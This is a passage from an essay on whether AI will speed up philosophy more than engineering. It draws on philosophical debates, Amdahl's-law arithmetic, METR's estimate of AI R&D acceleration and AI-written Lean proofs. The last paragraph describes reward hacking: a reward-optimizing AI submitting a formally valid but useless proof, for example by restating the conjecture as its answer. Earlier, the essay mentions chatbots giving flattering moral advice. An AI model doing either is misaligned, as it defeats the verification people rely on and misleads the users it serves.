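Stoljar says that philosophers now generally reject the second claim, and that this solves the problem. He thinks they have also solved the mind-body problem that Descartes posed in the seventeenth century, and that today's mind-body problem is a successor to it. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in Descartes's time. Even if Stoljar is right about Quine's problem, philosophers would still need to explain what fixes meaning if behaviour does not.

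Many of philosophy's successes are negative in this way. When Chalmers informally asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most of the suggestions were arguments against some fairly specific view. A standard example is the refutation of the idea that knowledge is justified true belief, using cases like the person who reads the right time off a stopped clock. Still, in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief.

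Bryan Frances thinks that philosophers agree on far more than the surveys suggest. Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, describes three kinds of claim that he expects most experts to accept:

- Claims about reasons, for example that anyone who thinks the mind is a non-physical substance has trouble explaining how it interacts with the body.
- Basic claims, for example that a belief can be reasonable but false.
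- Conditional claims. A consequentialist rejects virtue ethics, for example, but may agree that it is true if consequentialism is false.

Students can take months to understand some of these claims, so they are not trivial. Frances adds that the surveys found so much disagreement because of the questions they asked, and that physicists could easily draw up thirty questions that divide physicists just as much. According to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he has since listed 200 facts that he says virtually all philosophers know and other people don't, though the levels of agreement are his own estimates. He also concedes the point that matters most for Chalmers's thesis, which is that philosophers in 2015, unlike physicists, chemists and biologists, rarely knew the answers to the questions that had gripped their field in 1915. The same was true a century earlier.

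### If progress means understanding

Dellsén and colleagues argue that optimists and pessimists about philosophical progress often talk past each other because they mean different things by progress. They borrow four accounts of progress from the philosophy of science. A field might progress by getting closer to the truth, solving problems, gaining knowledge or gaining understanding.

Disagreement most undermines the claim that philosophy is gaining knowledge. Suppose a philosopher believes that people have free will, but equally able and well-informed colleagues reject her arguments. Many epistemologists think she should be less confident as a result. If so, she may not know that people have free will even if they do. But her theory could still be closer to the truth than its predecessors, because a theory can be close to the truth without anyone being justified in believing it.

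Herman Cappelen, another optimist, compares philosophy to a group searching for a gold coin in a haystack, where the group has found the coin once any member has. This works for coins because everyone can recognise one. If several searchers held up different objects and each insisted theirs was the coin, someone who needed to spend it would be no better off. AI developers are in a similar position when they ask philosophers how an AI should reason or whose values it should follow.

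Understanding depends less on agreement. Two people may disagree about free will but both see more clearly what each position implies. Chalmers agrees that philosophers understand the big questions much better than they used to, and many philosophers value this more than answers. In the 2020 survey, 56% chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Philosophy's record looks much better by this measure, and AI could improve that record without settling any of the big questions.

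But better understanding can also mislead people. Frances supposes, for the sake of argument, that the mind is not physical. Philosophers have developed precise tools for stating the view that it is physical, which make that view clearer and more attractive. They might then settle on a false theory partly because they understand it so well. Developers trying to find out whether an AI system is conscious could be misled in the same way.

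In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros define progress more broadly to include both an increase in true beliefs that amount to knowledge and intermediate steps towards them, such as finding an error in one's reasoning or a plausible alternative to one's position.

### Why philosophy is slow

Chalmers's first explanation is that philosophers lack arguments that compel agreement. Mathematicians argue from axioms and scientists from observations, both of which are hard to deny. A philosophical argument for an interesting conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can easily deny.

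One argument against the view that the mind is physical starts from "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no consciousness. Its proponents reason that people can conceive of zombies, that zombies are therefore possible, and that consciousness must then be something beyond the physical. In the 2020 survey, 16% of respondents rejected the first step, saying that zombies are inconceivable, and 37% rejected the second, saying that they are conceivable but not possible. Only 24% accepted that they are possible. Chalmers thinks that such arguments typically lead to more sophisticated disagreement, as defenders of a theory find out what they have to deny and build a better version of the theory around the denial.

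AI could search through far more arguments than people can, and it might find routes from premises that everyone accepts to answers on the big questions, but only if such routes exist. Experiments and formal logic have not removed the difficulty of finding them so far. To get from a result about the brain to a conclusion about consciousness, for example, philosophers need a further premise, which is often as controversial as the conclusion.

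Philosophy may be slow partly by definition, because people use the word for questions they have no good method of answering. Chalmers points out that this doesn't explain why some questions acquired a method and others did not. If AI invents such methods, a fair comparison with engineering should count the answers as conceptual progress, since otherwise the comparison would leave out AI's best results.

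Human minds may also be badly suited to philosophy. Colin McGinn thinks the problems have solutions but that people lack the mental capacity to find them. Peter van Inwagen reaches a similar conclusion from the slow progress so far. He argues that people are clearly not far above the level of intelligence needed to answer the big questions, and that it would be a coincidence if they were only just above it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that people already seem to be only just clever enough to answer a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, so the coincidence may not be so unlikely.

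If McGinn and van Inwagen are right, more intelligent AI might succeed where people fail. Chalmers raises this possibility, imagining artificial beings that build still more intelligent ones until some can answer the big questions. But Thomas Nagel has a different explanation, which Dietrich contrasts with McGinn's. People seem to choose freely when seen from the inside, but their choices seem to have causes like any other event when seen from the outside. Nagel thinks both points of view are unavoidable and in conflict. If so, greater intelligence would not remove the conflict.

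Too few people may be working on each question. Philosophy is a small profession compared with the sciences, and its researchers work on many different topics. When they move on from a topic, the field can lose what they learned. Frances gives the example of how beliefs come to be about things. Many leading philosophers worked on this question between 1975 and 1995, but far fewer do now. He fears that when interest revives, hardly anyone will study the old articles closely.

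AI could remove this obstacle more easily than the others. Clay and Ontiveros describe tools that would find relevant literature, summarise it, connect positions in different parts of philosophy and argue for a view as one of its defenders would. An AI that had read everything written on belief in those two decades could also keep the results in use.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that philosophers' output has grown over the long term without bringing agreement on the big questions. It adds that many philosophers spend years on papers that very few people read. If AI only increases the output, philosophers will have more arguments to read in the same amount of time.

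Some disputes persist because people use the same word differently. Chalmers thinks this is partly true of debates about free will, where one person may mean the ability to act on one's own reasons and another the ability to have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. AI could probably help here by restating each side's claim without the disputed word. But Chalmers thinks a real disagreement often remains once the terms are clear, especially about what people ought to do.

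### Is philosophy just another science?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the idea that philosophy is a special case. He considers it a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. In his view, its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. A theoretical physicist may work more like a philosopher than like an experimental physicist. Williamson also thinks that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, and Chalmers cites his judgement that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. Williamson's arguments are mostly negative, trying to show that each supposed difference between philosophy and science is minor or rests on a mistaken picture of one or the other.

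Wei Dai thinks there is a difference that matters. People understand how mathematics and science work well enough to write down idealised versions of them. For mathematics they have axiomatic set theory, which states the assumptions from which most mathematical proofs can proceed. For learning from observation they have Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each one a weight of

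$$2^{-\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the program in bits. A program of 10 bits therefore counts $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much as one of 20 bits. The surviving programs then predict what comes next, each in proportion to its weight. No computer could carry out this procedure in full, but it gives a fairly precise account of what good prediction would be. Dai knows of nothing comparable for philosophy and has challenged those who call it a science to produce it.

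If Williamson is right, the methods that make AI good at theoretical science may also make it good at philosophy. Philosophy could still fall behind when AI progress is rapid, because even a small difference in pace would add up. If Dai is right, developers might automate most of science and mathematics without knowing how to make an AI reason well about ethics or decision theory, or how to tell whether it does.

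Dai's comparison may set too high a standard for philosophy. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of set theory, and scientists made discoveries long before Ray Solomonoff published his theory of induction in the 1960s. People can evidently make progress with a method they cannot formalise. But mathematicians could still find mistakes by checking each other's proofs, and scientists could find theirs when their predictions failed.

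Philosophy lacks such feedback even if we call it a science. If an AI concluded that 2 + 2 = 5, its programs would soon fail and its bridges would fall down, but if it adopted a mistaken moral theory, it might never meet a failure that revealed the mistake, particularly if it had persuaded people to share the theory. Pure mathematics has no experiments either, as Williamson could answer, but mathematicians have proofs that others can check, while philosophers can usually reject a premise of an argument.

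Feedback also varies within philosophy. Chalmers finds only a few cases in which outside results have come close to producing consensus. In most of them, either science bears on a claim about the physical world, as relativity does on the view that only the present exists, or mathematics bears on a formal question, as Kurt Gödel's theorems do on the view that mathematics is only a matter of manipulating symbols. Such cases are much rarer in ethics and the theory of knowledge. AI trained on science and mathematics would therefore probably help first with the philosophy of physics or mathematics, and later, if at all, with questions like what counts as manipulating someone or whose values an AI should follow.

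## Would AI speed up thinking more than building?

Philosophers don't need laboratories, so a large number of fast AI thinkers might speed up philosophy more than engineering, where people have to build things and wait for test results. But engineers find out quickly and cheaply whether an idea works. Which field gains more depends largely on how much conceptual work people would still have to do themselves, at human speed.

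### Thinking without experiments

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that once there are huge numbers of capable AIs, philosophy should move faster than research that depends on observation. At that point, the main delays in research should come from the physical world. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast the researchers think. Philosophy would avoid such waits because it is mostly a priori, meaning that people can pursue it by reasoning alone. For example, nobody has to run an experiment to work out what to choose in Newcomb's problem.

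This argument is about speed, and Bentham's Bulldog says it "obviously doesn't suffice" to show that AIs will be good at philosophy. The essay gives other reasons to think they will be. People know many things they can't check, such as that stars go on existing after they pass out of view forever. People also acquired some philosophical insight even though evolution never selected for it, and developers could aim for it directly. Advanced AIs could also help design better ways of doing philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't estimate when. One doubt is that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. An AI that started from a mistaken moral intuition and thought a thousand times faster than a person might just reach a consistent but mistaken theory sooner.

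Mathematics is some evidence for the speed argument, since mathematicians don't need laboratories either and AI has recently been solving their open problems rapidly. But mathematicians can reliably check proofs, so their field is weaker evidence about fields without such a test.

Clay and Ontiveros think AI could change philosophy about as much as writing did, partly because the tools they propose could track far more connections between philosophical claims than any person can. To show how much philosophy depends on writing, they ask readers to imagine that every book, article and notebook vanished overnight. Philosophers would have to rely on memory and conversation, and could no longer learn from people long dead.

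The comparison with writing makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't show that philosophy would gain more than engineering. Engineers benefited from writing too, and philosophers have had it for more than two thousand years without agreeing on the big questions.

Clay and Ontiveros also say that a field has not progressed just because one isolated philosopher has. If that is right, an AI's discovery does not advance philosophy until other people have taken it in, and people read and change their minds slowly.

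### How much would people still have to do?

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when different parts of a job speed up by different amounts:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the original time that part $i$ took, and $s_i$ is how many times faster that part now goes. If half of a job becomes infinitely fast and the other half does not change, the whole job is only twice as fast.

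As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose engineering is 80% thinking and 20% experiments, and AI makes the thinking 50 times faster and the experiments twice as fast. Conceptual work needs no experiments, but people have to check its results without help from AI.

| Work | Time left, as a share of the original | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.80/50 + 0.20/2 = 0.116 | 8.6 times |
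| Conceptual, with 5% human checking | 0.95/50 + 0.05 = 0.069 | 14.5 times |
| Conceptual, with 30% human checking | 0.70/50 + 0.30 = 0.314 | 3.2 times |

Conceptual work gains more in the second row and much less in the third. The two kinds of work gain equally when the human share $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-h}{50} + h = 0.116,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.098$, or just under 10%. Faster thinking barely changes this. If thinking took no time at all, engineering would speed up 10 times and conceptual work $1/h$ times, so they would be equal at exactly 10%. Faster experiments matter more. If AI sped up experiments four times instead of twice, perhaps by replacing some of them with simulations, engineering would gain about 15 times and the break-even share would fall below 5%.

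For a philosophy paper that takes a year to write, ten per cent is only about five weeks. Journals often take longer than that to get reports from referees, though the paper sits unread for most of that time and the reading itself may take a day or two. The human share therefore depends partly on how people organise the checking, and on whether AI can safely take over some of it.

Faster answers also contribute to progress only if they are correct and people can recognise that they are. Suppose the AI's answers meet both conditions half as often as the answers people used to produce, while tests keep the success rate in engineering unchanged. Conceptual work with 5% human checking would then speed up about 7 times instead of 14.5, which is less than engineering would. It would lose its lead once the AI's success rate fell below about 60% of the human rate.

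Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job stay in fixed proportion, but engineers don't seem to work that way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared software as they had between 2021 and 2024. In analysing this figure, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, because the other half of the work would have taken as long as before. They produced eight times as much code, so they must have found ways to make the extra code useful, unless much of it was padding.

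Kwa then uses a standard economic formula in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and coding used to take a share $\beta$ of the time, a researcher's total output rises by

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

Kwa's central estimate is a little lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It could be nearer 2 if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. These are Kwa's own views, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

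Extra arguments are probably less useful to philosophers than extra code is to engineers. An engineer can try ten versions of a program and keep the fastest, but a philosopher who receives ten arguments for the same view still has to read them all to find out which contain mistakes. If so, human checking is close to a fixed requirement in philosophy, and Amdahl's law describes conceptual work better than it describes engineering.

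### Feedback, customers and second chances

Engineers can measure most of what they want to improve, and developers can use the same measurements to train AI. Wei Dai adds that developers may fool themselves with benchmark scores, but they can also check revenue from AI and, later, world production of chips and electricity. Alignment has no equivalent check, so in the end somebody has to judge whether a system is safe, and that judgement may be faulty.

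Dai also thinks failures in capabilities research (making AI more capable) are easier to recover from than failures in alignment research. A company whose training run fails loses money and tries again, but people who misjudge whether a very powerful AI is aligned may not get another attempt. Dai concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and that no amount of effort to automate alignment could remove this risk. Joe Carlsmith agrees that this is quite possible. Both worry that the people least concerned about the risk will push ahead fastest, and think norms or laws will probably have to restrain them.

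Conceptual mistakes aren't always easier to recover from than engineering ones. A bad argument in a seminar harms nobody, and a bridge collapse can't be undone, but people may act on a conceptual mistake for a long time without noticing it.

Paying customers can make this worse, because revenue rewards engineering progress fairly directly but rewards conceptual progress mostly when it helps make something else that people want to buy. Customers soon abandon a coding tool that writes broken programs, but someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice may be just as happy with a flattering answer as with a good one.

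Training AI to do science may often make it better at philosophy too. John Wentworth expects companies to feel market pressure to make AI good at conceptual thinking, since they want AI scientists and scientists have to notice bad assumptions. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about evolution, which gave people a general ability to reason that they later used for philosophy. An AI that learned to spot a confused assumption in biology might well spot one in an argument about consciousness. But biologists can usually confirm such a suspicion with another experiment, and training on biology would not obviously tell an AI which moral intuitions to start from.

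Evidence also helps scientists get rid of bad theories. Another participant in Carlsmith's discussion said roughly that a few people may see early on that a theory is right, then collect evidence until even the stubborn give in. Philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so someone with a bad theory can keep it, rise in the profession and hire people who share it. If AIs learn from what philosophers approve of, they may adopt bad theories too.

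### Does good judgement take years to learn?

Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, in a competition for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises his entry and the judges' criticisms. Laine thinks of wisdom largely as something people build up from experience, often over generations. If he is right, fast thinking may not be enough to produce wisdom.

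He contrasts two ways of reaching a good decision. Direct optimisation means searching for an answer on the spot, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of possible continuations. Amortised optimisation means reusing what was learned from past experience for each new decision, as a chess player does when seeing at a glance that a position is bad.

One of his examples is manioc, a South American root that is poisonous unless people prepare it in a particular, laborious way. Traditional cooks followed this method even though they could not explain why it was necessary. A sceptic might just boil the root, feel fine and persuade the neighbours to do the same. They could fall ill twenty years later, when nobody would connect the illness with the cooking.

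Thinking faster would not have made the illness appear any sooner. Some questions about AI may also depend on effects that take time to appear. People might need years to find out what constant conversation with persuasive chatbots does to their judgement, and a million AIs reasoning about it could not observe the effects any earlier. In such cases, Laine's account supports the view that engineering will move ahead first.

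It gives less support to that view for philosophy as a whole. Someone can believe the wrong theory of free will for twenty years without experience revealing the mistake. If experience never corrects such beliefs, its slowness can't be what holds philosophy back.

Language models also start with much of the experience that people have written down. Laine describes them as products of amortised optimisation, in which computation done during training is reused for later answers. He estimates, using a rumoured figure, that training GPT-4 took as much computation as having it write 20 billion words or word fragments. AIs could also pass on new lessons far more easily than people, since a developer can copy the best AI as soon as it has learned something. Even so, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, Laine expected models to automate a lot of routine writing and mathematics but less philosophy,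 because people find it hard to judge the quality of philosophical work, a problem that has little to do with experience.

Laine also modelled how the value of accumulated knowledge changes as growth speeds up. In one version, society's problem-solving effort grows at a steady rate $g$ and old results lose relevance at a rate $d$. The useful stock of past results, measured in years of current effort, is then

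$$\frac{1}{g+d}.$$

With growth of 2% a year and a loss of 3%, the stock is worth 20 years of current effort. If AI raised growth to 20%, it would be worth only about 4 years. Past experience would matter less but would still matter, which is roughly what Laine concludes. In the model, all past effort adds to useful knowledge, but in philosophy it is often unclear whether it did.

David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, doubted that wisdom has much to do with amortised optimisation. Following a tradition is sometimes wise and sometimes superstitious, and ideas can spread without benefiting the people who hold them. In his view, a wise person knows why a tradition deserves trust. He was also wary of building AIs whose insights people would trust without being able to see the reasoning. If Manley is right, AI may not need decades of experience to become wise, but people need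 to be able to follow its arguments, which takes time.

### How fast is engineering moving?

The best measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tried to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes the method. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay them, but it let them use its models for free.

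METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR considers the estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

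Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Treating the benchmarks differently gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

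Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Even METR, which saw the removed material, thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

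Twice the progress probably requires much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour:

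$$\text{labour speed-up} = (2\text{ to }3)^2 = 4\text{ to }9.$$

Cotra raises this to about 10, because researchers working faster use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Kwa cites a different formula, under which 3.5 times the labour would double the pace. The labour figure is therefore much less certain than the overall one.

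Whatever the exact number, AI seems to have sped up researchers' own work more than overall AI progress, because experiments still need scarce computing power. Philosophers would not have to wait for those experiments. If AI sped up philosophical thinking as much as it has apparently sped up Anthropic's researchers, and nothing else held philosophy back, philosophy might advance 4 to 10 times as fast while AI advanced twice as fast.

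That condition is doubtful. In April 2026 Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Kwa), and philosophers do very little that resembles engineering execution. Models have improved since April, but METR's November estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so we can't tell from it whether judgement has caught up.

Faster AI development also leaves less time for conceptual work. In the earlier example, the thinking would take 40 years without AI and the building 20. If the building goes twice as fast, it takes 10 years, so the thinking has to go more than four times as fast to finish first.

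### Nobody has timed philosophy

No study has measured how much AI speeds up conceptual work. Philosophy has no counterpart to the benchmark index, and existing surveys of philosophers are too imprecise to serve as one. Even if agreement on the big questions had grown ten times as fast as it did between 2009 and 2020, it would have risen by only about 0.6 percentage points a year, and changes in who answered the survey could easily mask a rise that small.

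Philosophers' own reports of whether AI helps them might not be reliable. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which software developers used AI on some tasks and not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR could correct them because it had timed the work and could see when a task was finished. Philosophers' estimates would be harder to check this way, because it is much less clear when they have finished working on a question such as free will.

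Researchers could run a similar experiment on philosophy by randomly assigning philosophers to write with or without AI for a few months, then asking experts to rate the arguments without knowing which papers had involved AI. This would show whether AI helps people produce arguments that other philosophers respect, and how much sooner. It would be harder to test whether those arguments lead towards the truth, since the experts might share the same mistakes.

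## What does machine-checked mathematics show?

Mathematicians can share mistakes too, but they now have software that finds them. Recent work in mathematics therefore gives some idea of how fast AI can advance a field of pure thought when a computer checks the work.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. It is also a programming language. To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, someone might write:

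```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line is a definition. A natural number $n$ (0, 1, 2 and so on) is even if there is some $k$ with $n = k + k$. The formal statement, which comes next, is that if $a$ and $b$ are even, then $a + b$ is even. The last three lines are the proof. They take the numbers $k$ and $m$ for which $a = k + k$ and $b = m + m$, and use $k + m$ as the number needed to show that $a + b$ is even. That leaves the equation $a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)$, which a built-in procedure called `omega` proves.

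Lean expands these lines into a complete proof in which every step follows from a definition, an earlier result or a basic rule of logic. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. `omega` is complicated and may contain bugs, but they can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel would reject the faulty proof. An author who hasn't finished can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean reports the gap.

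The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers had to deal with one in 2026. For important proofs, people therefore also run a second, independently written checker.

Automatic checking matters most for long proofs. Suppose a proof rests on 29,511 smaller theorems, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{29{,}511} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13}.$$

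Philosophers have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%.

### How the check helps AI

Lean can supply a verifiable reward for training a model, such as 1 if it accepts the model's proof and 0 otherwise. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Grading by hand is much slower. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to mark AI answers to ten problems.

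Models can also check their reasoning in Lean as they work, and in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues expect them to do so and discard whatever fails. Arguments are harder to check without Lean. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it and then reading it critically. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi does not take their agreement to show that the argument is correct.

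Many agents can also work on one proof without trusting each other. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the results, confident that each piece is correct. An agent can use another agent's theorem without understanding the proof, as long as it knows what the theorem states and that Lean has accepted a proof of it.

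### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in Lean. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so the advance was in checking the proof rather than in finding new mathematics. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which others. An agent could then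 prove a theorem by assuming the ones it depended on, while other agents worked on proving those.

The run lasted from 7 to 17 August and used about six billion output tokens (words or word fragments). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a final size of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

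The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, one agent approved a false statement, and a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Philosophers can't do this for most of their questions, because they have nothing to compute.

Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, so Anthropic still had to confirm that they fitted together. Its team rebuilt them as a single project and ran two outside tools on it. One confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement, and the other, an independently written version of the kernel, rechecked the proofs.

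Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a human project to formalise the theorem, funded from 2024 to 2029. Its current phase aims only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. But comparing five years with eleven days exaggerates the speed-up, because Buzzard's team is writing general, readable mathematics for others to reuse. By Claude's own assessment, nobody could read its proof as mathematics, and its versions of several famous theorems covered only the cases the argument needed.

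### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. On 26 October 2026, Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a computer-checked version of the proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

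The translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. The team had to make 34 noteworthy departures from the published work. The most serious case was a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is still true, and Axiom's team proved it by another route.

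This is encouraging evidence about expert judgement as well as about machines. Mathematicians had built a 15,000-page argument without any automatic check and reached the right conclusion, even though some steps were wrong. They managed this partly because they agreed on what would count as a mistake.

### New results, and how fast they came

AI has also been answering questions that people had not been able to answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number, $u(n)$, grows only slightly faster than $n$ itself:

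$$u(n) = n^{1+o(1)},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed number $\delta > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

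Another result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that this also holds for inputs that are far apart, so the whole map can be reversed.

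On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It is a map $F$ from three numbers to three numbers. Its Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but

$$F(0, 0, -\tfrac14) = F(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2}) = F(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2}) = (-\tfrac14, 0, 0).$$

Readers can check much of this by hand. For example, the third number that $F$ produces is $2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3$, which for the second input is $2 + 4.5 - 6.5 = 0$. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in a different proof assistant, Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

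*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

The same analysis found that 32 of the top 100 problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. That is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the earlier one-year record of four. The rate may fall once AI has worked through the problems within its reach, and famous problems are only one part of mathematics. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to measure. Still, AI seems to have sped up the solving of famous problems far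 more than it has sped up AI development, which METR estimated had roughly doubled in pace at Anthropic. A field of thought can therefore advance faster than engineering, at least if it has a reliable way to check answers.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. For example, the claim that $(n - 1) + 1 = n$ for every natural number $n$ is false in Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines $0 - 1$ as 0, so the left side is 1 when $n = 0$.

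Buzzard gives a similar example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem might refer to natural numbers instead of positive integers. It would be false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

People would soon notice these two mistakes, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A translation that is true but means something different from the original is more dangerous. The claim that $a - b$ is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, because $3 - 5 = -2$. But for Lean's natural numbers $3 - 5$ is 0, so the claim is true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

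An AI optimizing for reward could submit a proof that is valid but useless. Suppose someone asks it to supply an answer to an open conjecture and prove that the answer is equivalent to the conjecture. According to Lean's documentation, the AI could give the conjecture itself as its answer.

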